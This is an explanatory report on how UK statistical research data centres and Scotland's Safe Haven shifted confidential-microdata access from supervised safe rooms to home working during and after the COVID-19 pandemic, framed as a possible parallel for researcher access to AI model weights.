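# How statistical research data centres moved to remote access in the pandemic, and what it suggests for access to AI model weights

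## How confidential data were studied before March 2020

National statistical agencies publish totals, averages and rates, but keep the answers of individual people, households and firms in their files. Many questions in economics, epidemiology and social policy cannot be answered without those records. A research data centre lets approved outsiders analyse them without receiving a copy. Before 2020, researchers often had to travel to a supervised room to do this. When the pandemic closed the rooms in March 2020, agencies in the UK, the United States, Canada and Germany had to decide whether people could do the same work from home, and on what conditions. An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Those who want outside researchers to examine the weights without letting a copy out face a similar choice about how to give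 access.

### Microdata, and why removing names is not enough

Statisticians call the detailed records microdata. A microdata file has a row for each person, household or business, and a column for each thing the agency knows about them. *Expert Views on the Federal Statistical System* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, contrasts microdata with aggregated data such as insurance coverage by state. A table of coverage by state doesn't show any individual's answer.

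Agencies remove names and addresses before researchers see the records, but this does not always prevent people from being identified. *Standards des sicheren Datenzugangs in den Sozial- und Wirtschaftswissenschaften* (Schiller, Eberle and colleagues, 2017), a German survey of remote access methods, distinguishes direct identification, by a name, address or insurance number, from indirect identification, by several details that reveal little on their own. Its example is an exact job title combined with an exact place.

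In an invented town of 4,000 people, a file links everyone's tax and health records, without names. One row describes a 47-year-old woman who is a veterinary surgeon, earned 61,000 last year and has a diagnosis she has told nobody about. Thirty women in the town are 47, so someone who knows only her age and sex has a one in thirty chance of picking the right row. But she is the town's only vet, so anyone who also knows her occupation can find her row and read the diagnosis.

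A common measure of this risk is k-anonymity, which requires each combination of identifying details in the file to appear in at least k rows, so that a guess is right at most one time in k. *Five Safes*, a 2016 working paper by Desai, Ritchie and Welpton on access to sensitive data, mentions a k of ten, counted over all categorical variables, for the safest files, and a k of three, counted over age, gender and detailed geography, for files under licence. To raise k in the invented town, the agency could replace "47" with "45 to 54" and "veterinary surgeon" with "professional". The woman would then share these details with perhaps sixty others, but researchers could no longer use the file to study what vets earn.

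According to Schiller and colleagues, researchers could either take home a coarsened file, which sometimes lacked the detail needed for a meaningful result, or spend time and money travelling to the agency.

### The safe room, the remote desktop and remote execution

In the 1980s, according to Shen and Vilhuber's *Physically Protecting Sensitive Data* (2020), data holders thought it secure enough to send researchers floppy disks to read on a stand-alone computer in a locked room. In a modern safe room, the agency or a third party it trusts controls both the room and the data. A researcher books a slot, travels there and passes an identity check, sometimes by access card or fingerprint. The terminal inside either holds the data or connects to a distant server that only terminals in such rooms can reach. The researcher can scroll through the rows, run code and read results on the screen. The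 data stay on the agency's machine, and results can leave only after a member of staff has checked them. Researchers have to travel, seats are limited, and the researcher's university often pays to build the room. The UK Office for National Statistics (ONS) had rooms at two of its sites, Titchfield and Newport, and lists their normal hours as nine to four on weekdays.

Remote desktop access lets researchers use confidential data without travelling to a data centre. Before 2020, they usually connected from an approved office. The employer or the researcher guaranteed that only authorised people entered the office, and some agencies accepted connections only from network addresses they knew. The researcher logged in over an encrypted connection with a password and often a one-time code. The data file stayed on the agency's server, which did the computing, sent an image of its desktop to the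 office and received keystrokes and mouse movements in return. Some agencies also supplied the device, a thin client (a basic terminal, typically without its own storage), which Shen and Vilhuber price at as little as 100 US dollars. Schiller and colleagues point out that the image itself can show confidential rows, so someone has to make sure that only authorised people can see the screen.

With remote execution, researchers do not see the rows of data. The German pension insurance's research data centre ran a typical system. Researchers logged in to a website and submitted code written for a standard statistics package, which the centre's computers queued and ran on a dataset reserved for the project. Researchers received error messages immediately, so they could fix their code, but received results only after staff had checked them. The centre also capped the number of jobs per day to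 keep the server free, which could prolong an analysis. Agencies often supply a test file with the same columns and fictitious values for researchers to use when writing their code.

According to *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (2025), the US Census Bureau let approved researchers work on a synthetic version of the records from its Survey of Income and Program Participation. The synthetic records were kept on a server at Cornell University until October 2022. After working on the synthetic version, researchers sent their code to the Bureau, whose staff ran it on the confidential file and reviewed the output before releasing it.

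Remote execution gives the agency the most control, since researchers submit only code and receive only checked results. They cannot look through the data for extreme values that distort an average, and exploratory work is slow. Shen and Vilhuber point out that this restriction matters little to researchers who have fixed their analysis plan in advance.

### Output checking

Whichever way a researcher works, results are normally checked for anything that could identify a person or firm. Tables are the main concern. ONS generally wants each published count to cover at least ten people or firms, though it may set a higher or lower minimum for particular data.

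A threshold of that kind does not prevent every disclosure. Suppose the county around the invented town has twelve vets. A researcher asks for their average income and gets 50,000, then asks for the average of the eleven who work outside the town and gets 49,000. Both averages cover more than ten people, but together they reveal the income of the woman in the town, which is 12 × 50,000 − 11 × 49,000 = 61,000. Shen and Vilhuber call deliberate use of such overlapping requests a query attack, and note that it may work even against remote execution.

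Desai and colleagues prefer what they call principles-based checking to fixed rules. A checker applying fixed rules needs little statistical skill, but some harmless results are blocked and harmful ones that meet the rule get through. In principles-based checking, the threshold is a rule of thumb. The checker considers the context and may pass a table that breaks the threshold or stop one that meets it, and the researcher may argue the case. Both checkers and researchers need training for this.

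Countries differed in how they checked research results. Schiller and colleagues report that Scandinavian agencies often sent results out at once, stored a copy of each and inspected a random sample afterwards, while German centres had to check every result before release. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) describes checking as complex and often costly human labour, in a field already short of staff. Checking does not depend on where the researcher works, so an agency could keep it unchanged when researchers moved out of its rooms.

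### The Five Safes

Agencies needed a way to discuss all these controls together, and most of those in the English-speaking world settled on the Five Safes. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, trace it to a proposal that went to the ONS board at the beginning of 2003, for a laboratory in which academics could analyse sensitive microdata. That version had four parts, and the fifth, data, came a few years later. Each part stands for a question, and in substance Desai and colleagues put them like this:

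- Safe projects: does the research have a lawful and ethical purpose?
- Safe people: do these researchers know the rules, and will they keep to them?
- Safe data: how easily could someone recognise a person or firm in the file?
- Safe settings: how far do the place and the computer system prevent misuse?
- Safe outputs: could the published results give away anything about a single person or firm?

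"Safe" here marks a position on a scale. A "safe data" rating can be low, and a file with a low rating can still be open to researchers if the other controls are strong. Desai and colleagues borrow the image of a graphic equaliser, with five sliders that an agency sets separately and then judges by the overall result. Green and Ritchie show what this means for one dataset that an agency releases in three versions:

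| Version | Projects | People | Settings | Outputs | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open file on the internet | None | None | None | None | Very high: full anonymisation |
| Download under licence | Some: online application | Some: licence | Some: online guidance | None | High: for example, little geographical detail |
| Controlled access | High: human review of the application | High: compulsory training | High: isolated environment | High: staff review every output | Minimal: direct identifiers removed |

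By the same reasoning, an agency can relax its physical restrictions, and the argument for home access rests on this idea. Shen and Vilhuber write that doing so always adds risk, but that a data provider can compensate by admitting fewer or better trained people, approving only some projects, removing detail from the data, or checking outputs more strictly.

Green and Ritchie defend the framework but argue that safe people and safe settings depend on each other. In their view, safe use is f(people | setting, setting | people), with no agreed unit for any of it, rather than a simple trade-off f(people, setting), in which each part has its own value and more of one makes up for less of the other. How likely someone is to make a mistake depends on the computer system, and how well the system's controls work depends on the person's training. An agency that sends a researcher home therefore cannot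 assume that it still has the same "safe person" as before. The researcher could become more or less safe. Desai and colleagues expect a familiar and convenient way of working to encourage careful behaviour, because people have less reason to get around the rules, but concede that it also leaves more freedom to misuse the data.

### What a supervised room adds

Shen and Vilhuber judge that remote desktop access keeps most of the security of a safe room. In both cases, files stay on the server unless the agency releases them. The difference is in the physical security of the area around the screen.

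A secure room lets a data centre control who uses the data. With remote access, an authorised researcher could give a password to an unauthorised colleague, and although contracts and sometimes the law forbid this, the server would register only a correct login. A room also keeps out onlookers, who could read the screen over the researcher's shoulder in an ordinary office or at a kitchen table, and it can keep out phones and notebooks. The SafePod, a small standardised cabin that UK universities install for this kind of work, is a simple example. Cambridge University Library's *University of Cambridge SafePod* lists a door control system and CCTV among its features. Under the SafePod Network's *SPN User Policy and Agreement*, researchers have an induction before their first session and a locker on the outside of the cabin for personal possessions.

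Staff in the room can answer a question before it turns into a mistake, or notice that something is wrong. Supervision also deters misuse, since people behave differently when they think someone may be watching, though how much this is worth is open to doubt. In the experience of Desai and colleagues, nobody regularly monitors the cameras in such rooms, and electronic supervision and audit logs can be much more effective. An agency can keep logs wherever the researcher sits, but a log of what happens on the server will not show a phone held up to the screen, and critics point to this gap. *Not fit for Purpose* (2020) argues that remote environments are secure only as long as the user chooses to respect the controls, because a determined user could record the screen and extract the data with software, though at some cost and risk.

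### Who already worked remotely

Remote access to confidential data existed before the pandemic. Schiller and colleagues considered the data enclave at NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, the model for several later systems, including Sweden's MONA. Both MONA and the Secure Lab of the UK Data Archive let researchers use their own computers, with safeguards such as one-time codes or checks on the network address. Denmark and Finland also had remote desktops. France's secure data centre, CASD, supplied a sealed terminal that could only connect to its server. Australia's statistical bureau had gone furthest with remote execution, and answered many requests almost instantly.

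Other countries still relied more on secure rooms. Canada placed research data centres at universities, and Statistics Canada's *Formative Evaluation of Microdata Access* (2020), whose evidence was collected before the pandemic, describes a pilot that used sensitivity scores to decide which files people could open in an office and which required a secure room. The research data centre of Germany's Federal Employment Agency offered its most detailed files only in secure rooms or by remote execution, and it handled about 1,800 remote execution jobs in 2014.

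In the UK, *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (2019) reported that ONS had its own safe rooms and access points inside government organisations, with plans for more remote access. Researchers whose employers had a certified connection could access data on the ONS server from their desks at work, except for datasets that ONS restricted to safe rooms. After the safe rooms closed, ONS said that working on the same server from home was "not usually permitted because of data security concerns".

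## The UK Office for National Statistics: home access by priority

The ONS server that some researchers could already use from work belongs to its Secure Research Service (SRS), which holds business surveys, school records, cancer registrations and many other files. Researchers need ONS accreditation to use it. For full accreditation, they must pass a training course and have either a degree with a significant share of mathematics or statistics or at least three years' experience of quantitative research. An independent panel must also approve each project. When ONS closed its safe rooms in March 2020, researchers who had met these requirements lost access unless they could connect from elsewhere.

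### Assured Organisational Connectivity

The office connections run under a scheme called Assured Organisational Connectivity (AOC). To join, an employer such as a university or government department signs an agreement with ONS and shows that it meets standards for physical security, governance and technology. ONS reviews each employer's certification once a year, according to O'Donnell's *Remote access to secure data in the ONS Secure Research Service*.

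ONS thought the scheme had worked well, but by O'Donnell's count only four organisations had an agreement in March 2020. Other employers had connections under older agreements, which ONS was replacing with AOC. ONS told researchers with an existing connection that they could keep working from their offices, but lockdown had closed many of those offices.

### Applying to work from home

ONS worked out a temporary policy with its suppliers, security experts and senior managers. It also consulted the Department for Education, which owns the school records, and Administrative Data Research UK (ADR UK), a publicly funded partnership that was paying to expand the SRS. The policy let researchers apply to use the SRS from home if their employer had an AOC agreement or was about to get one. Employers with older agreements had to finish moving to AOC first.

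Applicants requested a form by email and listed the projects and team members that needed access. They had to make the case that the project was important to the current operation of government and public services, which included work on the response to COVID-19, or give another reason why it had to continue during the restrictions. The second option left some room for research that no department was waiting for, although the form also asked all applicants to explain how their work mattered to the UK government. They also had to give their deadlines and the effect of missing them.

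ONS staff considered each request individually with the data owners, who could refuse. ONS alone could not approve a project that combined school records with wage data, for example. It committed to responding within two working days.

Successful applicants read and signed an extended version of the service's security procedures. They had to be in the UK and could connect only from a computer supplied by their employer, through the employer's virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link between that computer and the employer's network. ONS monitored remote use and warned that anyone who connected without explicit approval would breach its security policy, and that both the person and their organisation could lose access. The risk to the organisation gave employers a reason to monitor their own staff.

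ONS staff still checked every result, but they put projects that directly informed the government's response to COVID-19 first, and told everyone else to allow up to five working days.

The conditions could treat two equally trustworthy people very differently. Suppose an economist at a university with an AOC agreement is evaluating a grant scheme for a government department. She fills in the form and hears back within two days. A second economist, with the same accreditation, is finishing a thesis on regional wages at a university without an agreement. He first has to persuade his university to apply for one. ONS warned that new agreements might take longer than usual, and it dealt with them in order of the research's importance to government. The low priority of his thesis therefore counts against him twice, when ONS ranks his university's application and when it considers his own.

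### Why the most urgent projects went first

Ranking projects by importance did not make homes more secure, so the risk that had led ONS to bar home access remained. But with the rooms closed, refusing home access could stop analysis that the government needed during an emergency. For that kind of work, ONS could argue that the benefit justified some additional risk. The argument was weaker for a paper that could wait six months, and the policy was explicitly "not an automatic extension of access for all".

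The ranking also kept the first group small. ONS said it might admit other important research if the restrictions lasted, once a "first tranche" of home connections had worked effectively and securely. Starting with few users limits the damage if something goes wrong and gives staff time to find faults in the procedure. The small start also let ONS show data owners, who had to agree to each project, that the controls were robust.

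However, the first tranche was a limited test of security. ONS did not publish a measure of what would count as secure, and a small group is unlikely to reveal a rare problem. If one home user in a thousand caused a leak each year, a tranche of 100 people would still have about a nine in ten chance of going a year without one. A start without problems could show that the connections worked and that people followed the procedure, but not that leaks were rarer than one per thousand users a year.

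ONS acknowledged that the policy would shut out some of its users and delay some research, but said it was essential not to create an unacceptable risk to confidentiality. Few AOC agreements were in place, so the employer requirement probably kept out more people at first than the urgency test did.

ONS treated its own staff differently. In *Protecting your Data at ONS during COVID-19*, Pritchard, then the deputy national statistician, writes that more than 3,000 employees moved to working from home almost overnight, and that staff could now open key data sources at home that they had previously used only at secure locations. ONS could equip, train and discipline its own staff but not a university lecturer, which helps to explain why it insisted on an agreement with the lecturer's employer.

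### More projects and more employers

The safe rooms were still closed in December 2020, when ADR UK (2020) reported that ONS was extending home access beyond high-priority work. Applicants still had to satisfy ONS on purpose, urgency and timescales. By July 2021 the tests had become broader. South (2021), in *ONS Secure Research Service (SRS) update*, lists the questions that ONS asked to establish a clear need for home access:

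- Is the project important to the UK's response to COVID-19, or to the current operation of government and public services?
- Would a delay seriously reduce the public benefit of the research?
- Did a government department or local authority commission the project, or is one affiliated with it?
- Does a time limit significantly affect delivery?
- Is the project's funding at risk?

The question about funding went beyond the government's needs, because a researcher on any topic could now cite a grant that was about to expire as a reason for home access. Data owners could still veto any project.

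Employers had to accept liability for misuse, approve the user agreement each researcher had signed, and promise that their staff would meet the legal and procedural requirements. In practice, a named person had to be responsible for these commitments. At St George's, University of London, a medical school, *Assured Remote Access to the Office for National Statistics' Policy* (2021) makes the deputy principal for research responsible for the contract with ONS, and has the research office keep a register of the accredited researchers who may connect.

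ONS also opened the SRS around the clock, whereas the safe rooms had opened only during office hours. In April 2020 it shortened its classroom training and moved it online, so it could keep accrediting researchers while the safe rooms were closed. By July 2021 it was training about 100 new researchers a month.

South counted more than 4,000 accredited researchers at that point, with over 600 live projects and about 115 datasets. ONS had cleared 2,000 outputs in 2020. O'Donnell puts the number of projects that connected remotely at around 200, which would be about a third of South's total, and many of these connected from home. The number of organisations with an AOC agreement had risen from 4 to 81, and ONS (2022) announced in February 2022 that it had passed 100.

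Home access does not account for all of this growth. The number of researchers and projects had been rising for some years, with funding from ADR UK, and the pandemic brought new data and new demand for analysis. The rise in AOC agreements is more directly linked to the policy, because a researcher needed one to work from home. Agreements that employers signed for lockdown also let researchers work from the office afterwards.

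The policy seems to have worked for research on the pandemic itself. ADR UK, a partner in the service and so not neutral, credited the policy in *Data analysis in uncertain times* (2021) with letting researchers continue work that informed the response.

In its first newsletter to researchers that year, ONS (2022) disclosed that a small number of people had broken the conditions of home access by connecting to the SRS over their home Wi-Fi without their employer's VPN, some by accident and some deliberately. It asked anyone who had done so to report the date and time at once, and said it rarely imposed sanctions for a genuine error if the researcher reported it before its investigators found it. Although the VPN was one of the main conditions, at least some connections evidently succeeded without it, so the rule relied partly on researchers' conduct and on detection afterwards. ONS did not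 report that any confidential data had leaked as a result. Its leniency towards people who came forward was probably sensible, since punishing every honest mistake would discourage researchers from reporting them.

### From temporary to permanent

ONS reported in *Introducing the Integrated Data Service* that by June 2022 the remaining safe rooms, in Newport and Titchfield, were working at full capacity again. The original reason for home access had gone. That summer, ONS announced in *Take part in User Research for the Integrated Data Service* that home access would become permanent wherever data owners agreed. Its stated reason was that the arrangement had "operated successfully for more than two years". ONS gave no figures on breaches or checks to support this, but it promised to review the operational measures now that home access was becoming permanent.

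ONS was also closing a third safe room, in central London, at about the same time. It was leaving the building as part of a wider reorganisation of government offices, and the new building had no place for a safe room. Researchers in London whose data owners or employers did not allow home access had to travel to one of the other two rooms or book one of London's two SafePod cabins.

Ritchie's *Home and remote access* (2024), a paper for a review of data services by the UK's Economic and Social Research Council, gives the fullest outside account of the reasoning. Ritchie, who also worked with Desai on the 2016 Five Safes paper, interviewed staff at secure data facilities in 2022. ONS explicitly weighed a higher risk in the setting, because someone might work in an unsuitable place, against tighter control over people, because their employers had made additional commitments. But it had made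 this argument only informally and had not yet set it out in a risk review. The facilities agreed that researchers generally followed instructions, and said that nobody had reported a risk to confidentiality.

This is useful evidence, but people who run a service have an interest in its reputation and can only report problems they know about. Ritchie favours wider access and recommends making home working the default in the UK, with data owners required to give evidence for any stricter rule.

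Despite the decision, Ritchie still describes ONS's arrangements as, strictly speaking, temporary, perhaps because his interviews took place in the year of the announcement. ONS's guidance for its data catalogue, *Access Service*, also uses the word "temporary" in its definition of the home route. In June 2024, after the change, a panel of the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees ONS, formally reviewed the service and renewed its accreditation as a provider of data for research (UK Statistics Authority, *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 28 June 2024*, 2024). The review covered the whole service and did not include a separate verdict on home access.

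### The rules for home working now

By 2026 the published rules no longer required a project to be urgent. ONS's *Accessing the Secure Research Service* sets two conditions for home access: every dataset in the project must allow it, and the employer must have an AOC agreement that covers it. If an employer has approval only for its offices, its researchers cannot work from home, even on data that would allow it.

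As in 2020, researchers must use their employer's computer and the VPN, and may not connect from abroad. Other conditions are more specific than before. Researchers must sign an assurance form that records their home address, and may work remotely only from that address. They may not use a phone or any other device during a session, except to receive a login code. ONS continuously monitors all access routes and can suspend anyone who uses the wrong one.

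Ritchie doubts that tying people to one address is wise. An academic using a secure network while visiting another university would break the rule, and so would someone using a secure mobile connection in a hotel room. Researchers may find such limits excessive and ignore them. He would prefer a rule that describes a safe place, such as one where nobody else can see the screen and the connection does not use public Wi-Fi.

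Enforcement is also technically difficult. Some employers route home users through a machine on the employer's network, which then connects to the data service. Ritchie points out that the service then receives the network address of the employer's machine, not the researcher's. ONS could not tell from that address whether the researcher was in a registered home, a hotel or a flat in another country, so it would have to rely on the employer's records and the researcher's honesty.

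### Which data still need a room

Data owners decide where researchers can access each dataset. ONS used to handle these decisions separately for each project, and researchers complained to Ritchie's team that this took time and made planning uncertain. In November 2023, ONS used its *Service updates* to introduce a standard label for every dataset. The current version has three levels. Level 1 data are available only in a safe room or SafePod, or at SafePoint, a newer shared facility at the London School of Economics. Level 2 data can also be accessed from an approved employer's office, and Level 3 data from the researcher's home as well.

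A project takes the level of its most restricted dataset. ONS gives the example of a project with five datasets at Level 3 and one at Level 1. Researchers can open the whole project only in a room. Adding one dataset to a project can therefore end home access to the rest of its data.

The catalogue lists a secure file of individual records from the 2021 census, which ONS (2025) controls itself, at Level 3, so a researcher with the right employer can study it at home. It also lists a linked file on about 38 million people who have been through English schools, colleges and universities, with their later earnings, employment and benefits. ONS's *Longitudinal Education Outcomes SRS Iteration 2.1 Standard Extract* (2026) puts this file at Level 2, so nobody may open it at home.

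The difference may lie in who owns the data as much as in how sensitive they are. Census records are sensitive too, but the body that runs the service is the only one that controls them. Four bodies control the education file, including the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs. Ritchie lists it as one of only two providers he reviewed that still required visits to a physical room for their own facilities.

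The veto helps explain why demand for rooms has not collapsed. Ritchie counted 21 SafePods at universities around the country and found that people sometimes had to book weeks ahead. He had expected home working to reduce demand but saw no sign that it had. He attributed this to data owners who insist on a room and employers who have not set up a connection.

He was surprised that AOC was not almost universal, since it requires fairly little of a university and saves its researchers a great deal of travel. The early application form was needlessly complicated for academics, but he attributes most of the delay to the universities. Some researchers also disliked having to use a university laptop, which might not be replaced often enough for heavy analysis. The number of AOC agreements has kept rising even so, and ADR UK's *Data access across the UK* reports 20 more in a single year.

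Researchers also had to wait for staff to check their outputs, wherever they worked. In 2020 ONS told them to allow up to five working days for a check. In November 2023 it asked them to allow at least ten, and recent requests had taken closer to 15 on average. Someone who no longer had to travel to Titchfield could still wait three weeks for a table. Home working may have reduced these delays a little, since colleagues who can look at results together on a shared screen have less need to request interim copies.

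### The Integrated Data Service

ONS had not expected the SRS to last this long. While it was widening home access, it was building a replacement, the Integrated Data Service (IDS), a cloud-based platform meant to link data from across government and make it quicker to use. South wrote in 2021 that the IDS would absorb the SRS in the coming years. The IDS had about 40 users in June 2022.

The plan mattered for home access because the rules would have changed along with the service. In a 2023 notice, *The future of the Secure Research Service*, ONS told users that individuals and organisations would have to make changes for the transition. There were some signs of a more open approach. Of the services that Ritchie examined in 2022, the IDS was the only one whose draft user agreement allowed researchers to share their screens with one another. The others tolerated screen sharing between accredited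 colleagues without putting it in writing, because they could not monitor it and knew it was useful to people working in different places.

In March 2024 ONS scheduled the SRS to stop taking new projects and datasets at the end of September 2024 and to run down until March 2026. The programme's board withdrew those dates in June after a review of whether the IDS was ready to meet the needs of SRS users, as ONS explained to researchers in *An important update about the transition from the SRS to the IDS*.

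In July 2025 ONS reversed the plan. It would run the SRS "indefinitely", according to its *Important update on the Future of the Secure Research Service*, and the IDS would accept no new applications for external research. In February 2026 ONS referred to the closure of the IDS programme, whose resources it had moved to improving its core statistics (ONS, 2026).

Outside researchers therefore still use the older service, including the home access that grew out of the 2020 policy. In 2025 about 1,900 people were actively using it at any given time, up from about 1,500 in 2023, according to ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025). In July 2026 ONS counted 868 current projects, 254 of which had started in the previous 12 months. The published totals do not separate home users from people in offices and safe rooms.

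## The UK Data Service and Scotland: home access by consent of the data owner

ONS could open its own census records to home users because nobody else controls them. The UK Data Service, by contrast, owns none of the collections and gives researchers access on behalf of the bodies that produced them, according to its *Research data handling and security guide for users* (2026). Those bodies set the terms of access, so when universities closed in March 2020, the service had to persuade them before anyone could use the data from home.

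Data owners had good reasons to be cautious. Welpton, who helped set up the service's secure system, writes in a 2021 post, *Celebrating 10 years of secure remote access in the UK*, that owners often take most of the risk if something goes wrong and get too little credit for allowing access. An owner may prefer complaints from a few researchers to the risk of having to explain a leak.

### How SecureLab worked from the office

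The secure system, SecureLab, is a remote desktop for the service's most sensitive files. In October 2020 it held around 70 datasets (Wiltshire, 2020, *UKDS COVID Data Dive 2020*). They included business data, long-running cohort studies and school records, some with postcodes, full dates of birth or answers about violence between partners or relatives.

SecureLab opened in 2011 so that researchers would not have to travel to a safe room. Welpton recalls talking Catherine Robinson of Swansea University through the first live connection by phone, which took a couple of attempts. Until then she had driven to Newport to use the same data.

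Researchers connected from a designated office, on a computer that their institution managed, and the service checked the computer's network address before opening an account. They could not download, copy or print anything, and staff checked every output before releasing it. But nobody supervised the office. The service relied on researchers to lock their screens and keep colleagues from reading them, and the UK Data Service's *UKDS SecureLab user guide* (2025) begins by stating that use of the system "is based on trust". Working from home was also unsupervised, so it was a smaller change for these researchers than for those leaving a safe room with staff and cameras.

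Most of the known breaches were also of a kind that can happen anywhere. At the UK Data Service's *Secure Lab workshop* (2018), staff described them as minor, procedural and not malicious. Most commonly, a researcher emailed the support team and mentioned a specific count from a table. Others gave their password to support staff over the phone, or showed results to a team member who had not yet done the training.

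### The conditions for home use

Scott, a member of the support team, later wrote that in mid-March 2020 the team wondered whether it would have to close SecureLab for the foreseeable future. The service first got data owners to agree that its own staff could process data at home. A week later it also let researchers connect from home where the owners consented, and it published a list of the datasets covered.

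ONS data had a separate procedure, and researchers who wanted to combine them with other secure data had to apply for the ONS data first. For data from other owners, the UK Data Service (2021) set nine conditions, which each researcher had to accept individually. Owners could add further requirements. None of the nine required the research to be urgent or useful to government, so a thesis on regional wages could qualify as easily as a study of the pandemic.

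The table compares the home conditions with researchers' duties in the office, and combines the two conditions about software. The office duties come from the service's guides of 2023 to 2026, so some may be more recent than the home conditions.

| Condition for home use | Comparison with office duties |
|---|---|
| Reach SecureLab only through the office computer, over a link that the employer has approved | New: office users may not connect from anywhere else |
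| Use only data whose owners have agreed to home access | New: owners had approved the project, but for office use |
| Keep security updates and antivirus software current on both computers, and save screenshots as proof | Partly new: extends to the home computer and adds the proof |
| Close all other windows and stay off the rest of the internet | Much the same |
| Have completed a course in information security awareness within the past 12 months | New |
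| Keep other people in the household from seeing the screen | Same duty, in a different place |
| Declare that the employer approves home access on the terms of the original agreement | New declaration, same terms |
| Stop when the temporary service ends | New |

A researcher at home could log in to her university's network, take control of the computer in her locked office and start SecureLab there. The server sent its screen image to the office computer, which passed it on to her. An intruder would have needed both her university login and her SecureLab login. The service did not have to approve a new network address for her, but it also could not tell where she was. Ritchie found the same problem with some home users of the ONS service.

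As at ONS, one owner's refusal was enough to keep a whole linked file out of her home.

### Whether the conditions balanced the risk

The UK Data Service defended the change in *COVID-19*, an article on how it kept research going. It argued that the Five Safes framework had proved its value, since relaxing some protections "is balanced by increasing assurances to data owners".

Assurances to owners are not one of the Five Safes, however, so the argument depends on whether those assurances strengthened any of the five. The service had relaxed its controls on the setting. Most of its conditions also concerned the setting, and several only applied existing office duties to the home. Output checking did not change. Owners could withhold their riskiest files, which reduced the sensitivity of the data available at home. Only the security course aimed to make the researchers safer.

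The course filled a gap, because the training that SecureLab users already had covers the law and the release of results but not computer security, which matters more when researchers look after the machine themselves. But universities often required such a course every year anyway, so many researchers would have needed only to find the certificate. The University of Westminster told its staff that most of the conditions were simple to meet, and expected them to need help only with the course and with signing up for its VPN.

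The service also took much of this on trust. Researchers kept the screenshots themselves. The UK Data Service's *UKDS SecureLab* (2023), a guide for applicants, told them they could connect as soon as they had submitted the form, without waiting for confirmation. A researcher who ticked every box without updating anything would still have had access.

The nine conditions also did not require the employer to own the home computer. Malicious software on a family laptop could capture confidential rows of data by recording the screen. Antivirus software lowers this risk but does not remove it, and the employer's IT staff could not inspect a machine they did not manage.

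The signed conditions did settle who was responsible. A researcher who had declared that nobody else could see the screen could hardly claim ignorance afterwards. *Homeworking for Special Licence and Secure Access Data* (Ife and Clarke, 2025), a training session for the service's users, lists penalties that range from retraining to suspension, loss of research funding and prosecution. An owner who would have to answer for a leak has reason to want such a record, even if it makes a leak only slightly less likely. The service's argument is therefore more convincing as an explanation of why owners agreed to home access than as evidence that the risk stayed the same.

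### Moving the training online

Researchers had to pass Safe Researcher Training to join SecureLab. This one-day classroom course covered confidentiality law, the researcher's responsibilities and the preparation of results for release. Like ONS, the service had to move the course online.

The UK Data Service ran its first online training session on 2 April 2020, ten days after the national lockdown began, and says it was the first in the UK to do so. Staff doubted that anyone would stay attentive through six hours on a screen, so they cut and combined the material to fit between 10:00 and 13:30. Two presenters alternated talks with exercises, polls and questions. ONS reviewed and approved the shortened course.

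Trainers had also checked each person's photo ID in the classroom. Online, Scott explains, they asked people to send a scan of their ID in advance by secure file transfer, compared it with the face on the webcam and then destroyed the scan.

Scott, Lichtwardt and Woods reported in *UK Data Service SecureLab* (2022) that the pass rate had remained consistent and that feedback was excellent. They gave no figures, but this is some evidence that the shorter course taught people enough to pass the test. A pass rate cannot show how carefully people behave at home months later. They also expected the course to stay online, and the UK Data Service still offers online sessions about every three weeks, according to its *Apply to access ONS data*.

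Requests for outputs fell at the start of the pandemic, while staff negotiated with data owners, and then rose, especially from late 2020. By 2022 SecureLab had 952 active researchers. By then, a new researcher could go from application to checked results without entering a data centre or a classroom, if the data owners had agreed.

### Scotland: one project at a time

In Scotland, too, the people running the secure system could not decide alone. Health officials set up the National Safe Haven in 2013 to give researchers a single way to request national NHS records. It has since expanded to areas such as education and the census, according to HDR UK's *The Scottish National Safe Haven*. Public Health Scotland owns the Safe Haven and its eDRIS team controls access, according to the Edinburgh International Data Facility, which provides the computing. Data controllers, the bodies legally responsible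 for the records, decide whether others may use them, and one of two Public Benefit and Privacy Panels approves each project.

Before the pandemic, some Scottish projects required a monitored computer in a safe setting, as Scotland calls its safe rooms. Researchers on other projects could connect over their university's network. Lockdown closed the main safe setting, at the BioQuarter in Edinburgh, and others around the country. In December 2020 ADR UK was still warning researchers that they temporarily could not access their data. Staff were asking data controllers whether they would allow temporary remote access, and a coordinator would contact the lead researcher if the controllers agreed.

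Some projects had obtained permission by then. eDRIS coordinators had to amend the data sharing agreements with the controllers, and the panel that first approved the project had to approve the change. ADR UK's *Access to secure data during the Covid-19 pandemic* (2020), an account by two researchers, Ben Matthews and David Henderson, notes that some amendments came through very quickly and others took longer, presumably because the panels had so many to consider. The UK Data Service could list a dataset once and let every approved project that used it apply. In Scotland each project had to go back to its panel, which let the panel weigh that project's combination of records but created a queue.

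Matthews, a criminologist at the University of Edinburgh, often ran statistical models that took four hours or more. He mostly worked in a different part of the city from the safe setting, so a long run there often clashed with his meetings. Working from home, he could fit the analysis around his other work.

Henderson's projects did not need a safe setting, but he had to use a computer at Edinburgh Napier University. He lived in the Highlands and travelled to Edinburgh once a fortnight. If he ran out of time to make a small correction to his results, it had to wait for the next visit, a delay that remote access removed.

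Neither man reported losing anything except the time it took to get approval. Henderson thought his home was in some ways safer than a university office, because at home he could make sure nobody else saw his screen, though he accepted that this would not be true for everyone. Logging in took at least five security steps, a mix of home, university and safe haven passwords and two-factor checks.

Those steps keep strangers out. Matthews recognised that the remaining risk lay with the user, and was confident that his training had prepared him for it. Both had obtained the access they praised, so their account does not reflect the experience of people whose controllers refused or were slow to answer.

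The two wrote that the Five Safes had held up, with more emphasis on safe people, and hoped that others would adopt the model after the pandemic. However, they described no new training or vetting. Their projects seem to have relied more heavily on the researchers' existing trustworthiness instead of adding a safeguard to make up for the loss of the secure room.

### What remained by 2026

The UK Data Service long described home working as temporary. Its November 2023 guide still required researchers to stop working from home as soon as the COVID-19 service ended. By December 2025, when Ife and Clarke ran their session, home working had become an ordinary option for eligible projects.

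The current rules close both gaps in the original agreement. The UK Data Service now screens each form, and researchers must wait for clear confirmation before they connect. They must always use a device that their institution owns and manages, but they no longer have to go through the office computer. They can connect from a managed laptop if its traffic runs through the institution's VPN. Some datasets may also require technical checks on the computer and network.

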